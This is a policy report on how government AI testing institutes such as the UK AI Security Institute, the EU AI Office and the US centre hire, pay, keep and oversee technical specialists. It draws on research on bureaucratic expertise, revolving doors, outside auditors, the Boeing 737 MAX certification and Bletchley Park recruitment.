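| Engineering | Tests start late, and apparent failures by the model turn out to be broken tools |
| Test design | Staff keep running public benchmarks on which every new model scores close to the maximum |
| Biology, chemistry or cyber security | Reports quote alarming answers but can't say whether the instructions would work |
| Statistics | Results change when someone repeats a test, and reports give scores without a margin of error or a token limit |
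| Security | Developers offer only restricted versions of their models, and outsiders discover leaks first |
| Writing for ministers | Officials ask for a second briefing to explain the first, or decide without reading either |
| Law and case management | Companies reply late or vaguely, and nothing happens to them |
| Economics | Companies pay their fines and carry on as before |

Most of these signs can have other causes. A developer may offer a restricted model for commercial reasons, and ministers sometimes ignore a clear report.

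Looking at where work piles up can help an institute see which skills it lacks. If six finished tests are waiting for its only statistician, it should hire another statistician, because hiring more engineers would finish tests sooner and make the queue longer.

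## Hiring, paying and keeping technical specialists

An institute that wants to hire a second statistician has to compete with the companies whose models it tests, and those companies pay far more.

### The pay gap

In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered its technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for researchers who study how to control AI agents. £145,000 is about $195,000 at the exchange rate in The Indian Express. Only senior leaders can earn more. In June the institute advertised for a new director at £100,000 to £162,500, according to its *Director AISI*.

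Company pay is harder to determine, partly because much of it comes as shares. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The biggest packages don't show what an ordinary engineer gives up by joining government, but even $1m is about five times AISI's top technical salary.

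Transformer found that the EU's AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU officials pay little tax, so the pay gap with Britain is smaller than it looks. A Londoner on £145,000 keeps roughly £89,000 (about $119,000) after income tax and national insurance. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the office's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector.

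US law caps the normal federal pay scale at a rate for political appointees, which limits most career staff to just under $200,000. A few senior scientific posts pay somewhat more. The best-paid testers in Washington and London therefore earn similar salaries.

Other public employers want the same people. The Ministry of Defence offered up to £185,000 for a chief AI officer, more than AISI's own director can earn, according to City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000*. Britain is also spending £100m on a national AI Biosecurity Lab, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026. The lab will presumably need some of the biologists AISI would like to hire. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a two-year post requiring security clearance at a much lower salary, £45,505 to £51,465.

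AISI can pay more than that because its technical posts are exempt from the government's pay framework for digital specialists. Each salary consists of a civil service base and a technical allowance. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base only, which is about £21,600 a year at that level. It would be £42,000 if it applied to the whole salary.

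Salaries under the exemption haven't kept up with prices. An older AISI advert, copied by the job site Jobijoba, lists the same total salaries as the current one but with smaller base salaries. At the lowest level, the base has since risen by £4,130 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Staff got a slightly better pension but no increase in total salary.

AISI could afford to pay more. An extra £100,000 a year for each of 100 specialists would cost £10m, a sixth of its average budget before the October increase. But the best-paid would still earn about a third of $1m, and ministers would have to defend paying dozens of officials more than the prime minister. So governments have to offer specialists something besides money, and they can at least avoid losing candidates to slow or rigid hiring.

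### Ways around normal hiring

The American rows below describe the general federal rules, and particular jobs can differ.

| Route | Speed | Length of service | Nationality and clearance | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British technical post with an allowance | Two to four interviews and one or two skills tests | No standard term advertised | Almost any nationality; some posts need clearance | AISI or the employee, under employment law |
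| US direct hiring | Faster than usual, since the agency needn't rank applicants | Permanent or fixed term | Normally US citizens | The agency, most easily during the first year |
| US excepted post | Fast, since normal competition rules don't apply | Often fixed term | Mostly US citizens | The agency, often easily for two years |
| US temporary exchange | Depends on the home institution | Two years, extendable to four | Clearance depends on the work | Either institution |
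| US guest researcher | Depends on the agreement and a security review | Set by the agreement | Foreigners are possible | The agency or the researcher |
| EU contract post | Several months or more | One year, renewable up to six | EU citizens | The Commission, by not renewing |

Britain's AI Security Institute is unusually open to foreigners for a body so close to the intelligence agencies. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it promises to sponsor visas for technical staff, while policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. But the two most common kinds of security clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A newly arrived Brazilian engineer could start work on safeguards after basic checks but be unable to read a classified report on the attacks she is trying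 to prevent. Managers therefore have to divide the work so that uncleared staff have enough to do.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025, mentions federal hiring, guest researchers and collaboration with non-profits as ways to work with the American centre. Under a temporary exchange, a university can keep paying a professor while she works for the government, so the federal pay limit matters less. Companies can't normally lend staff this way. Exchanges and guest posts help bring in scarce specialists quickly, but an institute that relies on them may lose half a team when the agreements end.

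The European route is the slowest. Applicants for the AI Office's 40 or so new posts had to respond by 8 September 2026 for jobs starting at various times in 2027, so a successful candidate could wait four to sixteen months. Candidates have to register in an EU recruitment database, pass a computer test and attend an interview, and the European Commission warns that passing the test doesn't commit it to an offer. It can also postpone or cancel the recruitment once it knows its budget. Those hired get a one-year contract in Brussels. The Commission may well renew it, but a specialist with a family and another offer has little reason to take that risk.

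### How the British institute grew

In February 2024 the AI Security Institute reported that it had taken on 23 new researchers since October. By May it had more than 30. Transformer put its technical staff at about 90 in August 2025, and by June 2026 it had more than 100. Growth was therefore faster before August 2025 than after, unless the June 2026 total was well above 100.

AISI told Transformer in August 2025 that it had around 250 staff in total, but it put the total at approximately 200 in a June 2026 advert for a director. It may have lost staff, or the earlier figure may have included contractors and people on loan. Both totals are at least double the New York Times's figure. The upper estimate for the American centre is based on AISI's size, so using 200 would raise that estimate from about 40 people to about 65.

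In material written to attract applicants, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says its staff have substantial funding, computing power, priority access to the best models and a close-knit team. It opened a San Francisco office in 2024, partly to hire more people. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that ministers had freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy. Neither account is independent evidence of the institute's success. Its funding is better evidence, since AISI started with £100m while the AI Office had €46.5m.

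The taskforce that became AISI also hired well-known people first. In its first 11 weeks, it recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and professors from Oxford and Cambridge. Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that good scientists attract others. They add that the British and American institutes used hiring from frontier companies as a formal measure of their performance.

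AISI has had more trouble keeping its leaders. Its careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post in September 2026. The institute has shown no obvious sign of decline since, but people who joined to work with a particular scientist may leave when that scientist does.

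### Why the AI Office took so long

The AI Office had no permanent head of its safety unit from June 2024, when the Commission set the office up, until the end of 2025. The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, ran the unit in the meantime, according to tportal. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported Delescluse's selection on 19 December 2025, and the Commission appointed him the following January. Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience, had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges but had no direct experience of AI safety.

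The post of lead scientific adviser, who guides the testing of general-purpose models, was open for at least a year. Applications closed in December 2024. By May 2025 the Commission had received "dozens of applications" but still had no adviser, according to Kroet's Euronews report, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. At one point the Commission looked for a candidate among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel thought this was hopeless, because the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a highly qualified AI scientist. The post was still vacant when Delescluse was appointed to his. It eventually went to an outsider, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify that complex systems behave as intended. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro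 Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* places the appointment around the start of enforcement.

Transformer heard several explanations for the delays:

- **Pay.** Rigid pay scales leave managers little room to make a better offer.
- **Speed.** Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, described this.
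- **Citizenship.** Staff normally have to be EU citizens, and managers feel pressure to balance 27 nationalities even though no rule seems to require it.
- **Place.** Europe has few specialists of the right kind, and many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

Pay probably explains less of this than the Commission's critics think. AISI also pays a small fraction of what companies do, and dozens of people applied to be the scientific adviser at the salary on offer. The slow process looks like the bigger problem, because the Commission could have chosen someone in weeks. Requiring citizenship is also partly a political choice. Kroet recalls that in 2023 the Commission picked an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. The rules allowed it, but she withdrew after protests from President Macron and others. Officials choosing an AI adviser a year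 later had good reason to be cautious.

The office did recruit some strong technical staff during this period. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted people from Oxford, Google and AISI. At least two of its staff left for AISI in 2025. By late 2026 both senior posts were filled, but the office was still short of people. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

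### The American hiring drive and its reversal

The United States tried to recruit across the whole government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered an "AI talent surge", and two months later the federal personnel office approved direct hiring for several kinds of AI job. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. Only a small share of them went to the US AI Safety Institute, but it did hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety.

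President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. That month the administration began dismissing thousands of employees who were still on probation, and NIST lost dozens. There is no reliable public count of how many worked on AI safety.

People hired quickly in 2024 were still on probation in early 2025, which made them some of the easiest federal employees to dismiss. Ten months later, NIST was advertising for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber specialists and biologists again, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. Applicants who remembered the dismissals would have wondered how secure the jobs were, and the removal of the centre's new director within days in April 2026 would have discouraged them further.

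### Why experts accept lower pay

Some specialists take large pay cuts. Many of AISI's staff left multimillion-dollar packages for what some of them called a "tour of duty", according to The Indian Express. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads one of its red teams, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value rose from about $4bn at the start of 2023 to possibly $900bn, and he calls the decision "expensive" but right. Some of these people had probably already earned enough to afford the cut, but a 30-year-old with children and no shares might not be able to.

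*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) gives a more general explanation of why officials become experts and stay. Its model has a legislature and an official, who interact over two periods. The legislature can't tell whether the official is a "zealot", who cares what policy the government adopts, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay.

In each period, the legislature first decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far she may move policy from the standard setting. The result depends on the policy she chooses and on facts that nobody knows at first. She can learn those facts before choosing only if she has done the work of becoming an expert. After the first period, she can stay in government or leave for a better-paid job.

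A slacker always leaves, because the other job pays more, and so never bothers to learn. A zealot still cares about the policy after she leaves, so she has to consider who would replace her. She stays if

V₁(D₂) − [qV₁(D₁) + (1 − q)V₀(D₁)] > w − r

Here w is the outside salary and r is the government salary. V₁ and V₀ are the values she puts on policy made by an expert and by a non-expert. D₂ is the discretion she would have as an experienced expert, D₁ is the discretion a newcomer would have, and q is the chance that the newcomer is a zealot, who would also become an expert. The left side is therefore how much better she thinks policy would be if she stayed, and the right side is the pay she would give up by staying.

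Suppose a legislature wants a safety rule to score 0 on a scale of strictness, and the official applying it prefers a slightly stricter 1. Depending on facts about the models that are not yet known, the standard rule will turn out either 3 points too strict or 3 points too lax, with equal probability. If the official has no discretion, the result will miss the legislature's target by 3 points every time.

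Now the legislature lets an expert adjust the rule by up to 3 points. When the rule would otherwise be too lax, she tightens it by 3, which brings it to zero, the legislature's aim. When it would be too strict, she loosens it by only 2, because she prefers a result of 1. On average, the rule now misses the legislature's aim by half a point. It also misses hers by half a point, down from 3, so staying is worth 2.5 points to her if her replacement would have neither expertise nor discretion. If she values each point at £30,000 a year, she will accept a pay cut of up to £75,000 to stay. But if the legislature takes away her discretion, the rule will be the same whoever has the job, so she leaves.

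In the model, job security also makes people more willing to learn, because they have longer to use what they know. Raising pay helps keep experts, but a legislature that pays more than the private sector also keeps slackers, who still don't develop expertise. A zealot who expects plenty of other zealots to follow her has less reason to stay, because they will do the work in her place.

Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have either experts with their own opinions about policy or no experts at all. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on their model describe discretion as a way of "compensating" civil servants when money is limited.

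### Influence and its risks

If Gailmard and Patty are right, a testing body whose results change nothing will lose its experts, even with a good budget. The American centre fits this prediction. Its tests had little influence on the Mythos decision, it stopped publishing reports, and staff left. But they may have left because of director turnover or better offers elsewhere, so the case is only weak evidence. The AI Office will provide a better test. It gained real powers in August 2026 without a big change in pay, so if influence matters as much as the model implies, its 2027 recruitment should be easier than the last round.

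The model fits AI specialists imperfectly. Its results concern knowledge worth more inside the agency than outside, such as how to get a minister to act on a finding or how a particular investigation works. Skill in attacking frontier AI models is worth more at a company. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) studied pay and promotion in public agencies and found that the policies needed to keep committed experts are quite different when their expertise has value in the private sector. So a testing body probably can't rely on influence alone to keep staff. Each year they spend learning from unreleased models also raises the salary a company would offer them.

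AISI's testers don't set policy either, so they have less discretion than the official in the model, though they have some control over what they study. In its adverts, the institute promises "direct influence" on how governments and companies manage frontier AI, and the freedom to pursue research without pressure to make a product. The adverts are probably exaggerated, but they indicate what AISI thinks will persuade someone to accept less money.

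Officials who care enough to take an 80% pay cut may pursue their own aims instead of the public's. They do in the model, where the official in the example left the rule at 1 when the legislature wanted zero. At a testing institute, someone who joins because she fears that AI will escape human control may design tests that make escape look likely, or leave a caveat out of a brief. Someone with the opposite view could skew tests and briefs the other way.

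*Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (Gailmard, 2001) models what happens when officials can ignore a legislature's instructions. When the officials' aims differ more from the legislature's, the legislature builds more of its own knowledge of the subject and delegates less. Officials in the model want disobedience to be difficult, because a legislature that trusts them will give them more discretion. This suggests that the staff of a testing body would benefit from rules that let outsiders check their work.

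A reasonable compromise is to let specialists choose the tests and methods but leave ministers or a regulator to decide what to do about the results. Under the specimen mandate the institute already publishes its methods, and its outside reviewer could also look for tests designed to give a particular answer. In return, the minister would have to reply in writing to every serious finding within, say, 30 days, though she could still reject it. It is uncertain whether a written reply is enough influence to keep an expert who could earn $1m elsewhere, but it is better than no reply and takes the government little effort.

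### The first year

The workload suggests that a new national testing body needs about 100 technical staff, but it is unlikely to hire that many in its first year. AISI had just over 30 about 11 months after its predecessor's team started work in June 2023, and took more than two years to reach 90. Thirty is an ambitious but realistic target for the first year.

- **Months 1 to 3.** Ministers approve the exceptions to normal pay and nationality rules in writing, and allow contracts of at least three years. They appoint a director and a chief scientist, approaching good candidates directly as well as advertising. The director hires a head of security and an experienced recruiter, and starts the vetting of anyone who will need clearance.
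- **Months 4 to 6.** The chief scientist recruits about ten people, mostly engineers, with one senior specialist each in cyber security and biology. They test an open-weight model, which needs no developer's permission and soon exposes any broken tools.
- **Months 7 to 9.** Another ten technical staff join, including a statistician. The director also hires an operations manager and someone who can write for ministers. The team tests its first unreleased model.
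- **Months 10 to 12.** The team grows to about 30. Managers offer extensions to people on short contracts well before they expire, and make sure that at least two people can do each essential job.

The government should fill the two senior posts first, because specialists will ask who they would be working for. If either post is still empty after six months, the government should change the salary, the nationality rule or the selection process, because advertising the same job again will probably fail too. An acting head can keep the work going, but few good scientists will change jobs to work for someone who may leave before they start.

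Short tenures are harder to interpret, since a body that recruits for tours of duty expects people to leave. If it has 100 specialists who stay for two years on average, it has to hire 50 a year to remain the same size, or about 33 if they stay for three. It is more worrying when people leave before finishing their first project, or when several leave the same team within a few months. Managers should ask those who leave what happened to their last piece of work. If most of them don't know, the problem is probably a lack of influence, which a pay rise won't fix.

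Specialists who do a lot of administration are easy to miss, because the work gets done and nobody complains to the minister. Having staff log their time for one ordinary week is enough to find them. If 40 specialists each spend a day a week on purchase orders, travel and meeting notes, the institute loses the work of eight of them. AISI has roughly one non-technical employee, counting policy and national security staff, for each technical one. A new body that hires only scientists to raise its technical headcount will end up paying them specialist salaries, such as £125,000 for a virologist, to do administrative work.

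## Using industry experts and outside assessors without depending on them

Many of the specialists a testing body hires have worked for the companies whose models it tests, and many will go back to them. If a government refuses to hire such people, it will be left mostly with testers who have never worked on a frontier model. It can also hand work to outside assessors, organisations that test or audit models for the government or in its place. But these recruit from the same small group of people, and developers are often their customers. Both options risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public.

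### When regulators join the industry

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for regulatory capture at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether to grant each application, and busy supervisors mostly approve their decisions with little scrutiny. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

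Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them, and then to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. They compared how the same examiner treated his future employer and other firms, allowing for differences in the quality of firms' applications. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical group, so examiners couldn't pick easy ones from firms they liked.

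Examiners granted about 8 to 12 more patents per 100 applications to the firm that later hired them, an increase of 13% to 18%. Other inventors cited these patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests they were weaker.

Patent examiners who later joined a firm had granted it more patents. They were also lenient towards other firms in the same postcode, where they might have hoped to find a job. They favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The effect was largest in years when firms were hiring. These patterns make the hope of a job the most likely explanation, rather than simple admiration for the future employer's work, although the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed and does not show that anyone made an explicit deal.

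Research on financial regulators is more reassuring. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial firms that hired former officials of agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2001 and 2015. According to the journal's summary, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average in the quarter after such a hire. The firms also reduced their debt relative to their size. Neither change followed when a firm hired someone from an agency that didn't regulate it.

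Shive and Forster found little sign that agencies fined these firms less in the two years before or after the hire. They could see only public enforcement, so they conclude only that any trade in favours was "not flagrant". The hire may not explain the fall in risk, because a firm may hire a former regulator after it has already decided to become safer, perhaps under pressure from the agency.

Other studies also link the revolving door to tougher enforcement. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang report that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions than those who don't. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013) found that more people entered bank regulation when enforcement was more intense, the opposite of what a trade of favours for jobs would produce. Zheng's *The revolving door* describes a possible explanation, which is that officials enforce rules strictly to show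 future employers how well they know them.

The effect therefore seems to depend on the job, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agencies. In AI, a tester impresses developers by finding a serious flaw that their own staff missed, so the hope of a company job may make her more thorough, though she could still keep her best attack for her next employer. An official who decides whether to delay a release is more like a patent examiner, because a lenient decision is worth money to the company and is hard for outsiders to recognise. She also has fewer possible employers than an examiner, so she may lose a good part of her job prospects if she angers one of the half a dozen frontier developers.

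### Shares, recusal, waiting periods and bans

The simplest remedy is to make staff sell their shares in AI developers. This can be expensive for them, as it was for AISI's chair, and shares in an unlisted company may be hard to sell. A sale can also bring a large tax bill, though US federal officials who have to sell can postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into approved investments. Staff who sell may still hope to return to the company, but they no longer have the most direct reason to want its share price to rise.

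Another remedy is recusal, in which an official stands aside from decisions about a former employer. This works well only in a large institute. Suppose a small institute's only two virologists both came from the same developer. If they must stand aside from that developer's models for two years, nobody at the institute can judge the biology tests on those models. The director could let them design tests for all developers but have someone else mark the answers and write the findings. She could also borrow a virologist from a university or an allied institute.

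Waiting periods apply when people leave. A rule barring patent examiners from joining certain firms would probably have reduced the bias, but Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend one. They warn that it could deter talented people from becoming examiners, and add that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

A long wait would be especially unattractive to AI specialists, because a year away from frontier research makes their knowledge out of date. Paying them while they wait would cost the government little. If 50 specialists left an institute each year and half of them went to developers, paying those 25 people for six months at £145,000 a year would cost about £1.8m, or 3% of AISI's average budget before the October increase. But a specialist with a $1m offer would still lose about $400,000 over the six months, and she would know that before she joined the institute.

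A narrower rule would deter fewer people. Some American aviation inspectors and engineers can work for a company they oversaw, but can't represent it in dealings with their old agency for two years after they leave. A similar rule for AI would let a tester join a developer's safety team immediately, but would keep her out of the developer's negotiations with her former colleagues over access and findings.

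The strictest remedy is to ban former company staff, as the White House in effect did when it removed Collin Burns. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests milder limits for the private regulators he proposes. People who recently worked at a frontier developer could not sit on the board, and the law would cap the share of staff with industry experience. A cap still lets a body hire the best candidates, but a body with 30 staff and a one-third limit could employ only ten people from industry at a time, so an eleventh good applicant would have to wait for someone to leave.

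Everyone should sell their shares and stand aside from findings about a recent employer, but testers and decision-makers probably need different rules when they leave. Officials who can delay a release or impose a fine should wait before they join a developer, and the government should pay them while they wait. For testers, the narrower rule on dealing with former colleagues seems enough.

### Who pays, who chooses and who checks

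Outside assessors can have the same conflicts of interest as individual officials, and a government has less control over their hiring. The arrangements below differ mainly in who pays the assessor and who can replace it. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research with a private firm (CAISSI and Scale) | Probably each side, for its own costs | CAISSI and the firm, by agreement | CAISSI |
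| Federally funded research centre (proposal) | The federal government | The Defense Department | The agencies that make the final decision |
| Licensed private body (Ball's proposal) | Probably the developer | The developer, from a licensed list | A government commission |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Probably the developer | The developer, from a list approved by the state's attorney general | The attorney general |
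| California's AB 1405 | Probably the audited company | Probably the audited company | A state agency that registers auditors |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | State officials |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Nobody with legal power |

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test released on 28 October. Its 600 questions cover knowledge that someone could use to make either useful or harmful substances. Scale AI, a private company that builds tests and sells training data, ran it on about 30 frontier models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

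The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale built the test with help from CAISSI's staff. The two sides work under a joint research agreement rather than an ordinary contract. Under such agreements a federal agency can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner. Scale therefore presumably covered its own costs, which would appeal to a centre with $10m a year.

Scale has possible conflicts of interest, however. Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of the company in June 2025, four months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership. There is no sign that this influenced DualChem. But Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them, and some of its customers would benefit from seeing them. CAISSI should know who at Scale has access to the questions, and should have its own chemists mark a sample of the answers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head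 of policy, agrees that the government must interpret the results and make the decisions itself.

Federally funded research centres are non-profit organisations that do technical work for a sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using them as assessors, and names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and defence contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

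This arrangement solves the problem of developers' money better than the others. But the proposal is meant to check the NSA's tests under Executive Order 14409, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. A sponsor outside defence, such as the Department of Energy, would make the check more convincing.

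**Licensed private bodies.** Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private regulators, and developers could choose which one to join. Each regulator would set safety standards and audit its developers every year. A developer that passed would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission would periodically review the regulators and could revoke their licences.

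Ball wants competition because a single government regulator tends to become slower and more expensive, and because private bodies could experiment with new methods, such as using AI to monitor compliance. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Under his proposal, if a regulator loses its licence for negligence, all its clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore avoid a regulator known to be lax.

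The threat to revoke a regulator's licence would be more credible in an industry with hundreds of companies. If one private regulator oversaw three of the six leading developers, revoking its licence would immediately expose half the frontier industry to lawsuits, and the commission would face great pressure to find another solution. A regulator with three clients would also lose about a third of its fees if one of them left. Ball calls the penalty "a blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. With smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, the commission could act before a disaster.

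California's SB 813 resembles Ball's plan, and Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, supported it. AB 1405 has AI auditors register with the state so that people know where to report a dishonest one. Illinois' SB 315 would legally require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to accept outside auditors, but nobody can enforce that promise in court.

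A legal duty to be audited is better than a voluntary promise because the developer can't cancel the audit after a bad result. But the duty alone doesn't make the auditor independent, since the developer may still choose a friendly firm and replace it if it becomes difficult. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, so that an auditor has no reason to please the developer it audits.

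### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. MCAS could act on a reading from just one sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking. Aircraft makers have done such work for the FAA for decades, and a 2005 reform gave them more authority. Boeing employees called authorised representatives verified for the FAA that designs met its rules, but Boeing paid them and could affect their careers.

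The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out several things the FAA didn't learn from them:

- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
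- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 and 2016 representatives asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. The concerns raised in 2016 stayed inside the company.
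- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash.

The rules allowed some of this silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied felt "undue pressure", and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed with the House report on the main points, which matters because Democratic staff wrote that report and might have been hard on a large company and a Republican administration's regulator. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found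 that Boeing's system didn't make its representatives independent enough.

The FAA's own staff were few and sometimes ignored. Its office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The AI Office's safety unit has about as many, but the FAA office oversaw only one company. The House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. Even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff.

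In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now has to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts for it, and these employees can speak to FAA staff directly. Managers who interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the controls without a pilot's command. The law also restricts delegation for new critical features until the FAA has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

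These changes would be good for AI oversight too, although nobody yet knows whether they would prevent another failure like MCAS. A developer's safety staff might one day do much of the testing for a government, since they know the model best and there are more of them. They would need direct access to officials and protection from their managers. The government would also have to decide for itself what counts as a new model. Boeing had an interest in presenting the MAX as a modest update of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and a developer may have a similar interest in describing a heavily retrained model as a minor version.

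### What the government has to keep in-house

Studies of how people use a model and how it affects society are among the safer tasks to delegate, and Stein and colleagues estimate that they make up a bit less than half of the testing work. The government itself should run the dangerous hacking and biology tests that their method reserves for it, investigate serious incidents, and make the final decision about a model.

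An oversight body needs enough skill to catch an outside assessor's mistakes, and the cheapest way to do that is to repeat some of the assessor's tests. If an assessor gets one test in ten badly wrong, government staff who repeat five tests chosen at random have a 41% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. Repeating 20 raises the chance to 88%. The assessor must not know in advance which tests the staff will repeat.

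Repeating a test won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. So the government's own specialists should write some of the questions, keep a set of tests that assessors and developers never see, and read the raw records as well as the summaries. They should also be able to call the person who ran a test without going through her manager. An FAA specialist who asked for the 2012 simulator results might have learned about the ten seconds, but he would first have had to know that MCAS was important enough to ask about.

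To check outside assessors' work, the government needs at least two people in each main field who can run the tests themselves, since one may be on leave or have to stand aside. If it can't hire two such people in biology, it shouldn't delegate its biology tests, because nobody could tell whether the assessor had done them properly.

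## Wartime codebreaking as a model for recruiting and organising experts

Britain was also short of codebreakers in the late 1930s. Its codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, handled about 14,000 cables in the last three months of 1936, up from under 11,000 in the same months of 1934. Its staff kept up only by working overtime, according to Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston*. A war would bring far more messages, many enciphered on the Enigma, a German machine whose settings changed every day.

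Alastair Denniston, the agency's head, dined at Oxford and Cambridge colleges ahead of the war and secured promises of help from academics. *Historicising knowledge-intensive organizations* (Grey and Sturdy, 2006), a study based largely on the agency's archives, reports that the agency's university contacts picked out about 60 suitable men before the war. Some took a course in peacetime, and all had joined by the time war broke out in September 1939. By then the agency had moved to Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire.

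Most of these early recruits were recruited through someone they knew. A history tutor at Cambridge suggested his student Harry Hinsley, who later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Denniston interviewed Hinsley in July 1939, noted that he was good with old documents such as the Domesday Book, and asked whether he would prefer government service to conscription, according to Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley*. In April 1940 an Oxford professor of ancient history told Alec Dakin, who had studied Egyptology, that he might be suitable for secret war work, and Dakin went to Bletchley a few weeks later. A Cambridge student found an anonymous note in her pigeonhole inviting her to an interview.

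Jot101's *Wartime codebreaking* recalls that Denniston wanted "men of the Professor type". In practice they were mainly mathematicians and linguists. The General Post Office supplied technicians, and the School of Oriental and African Studies became important because it was the only British university institution that taught Japanese.

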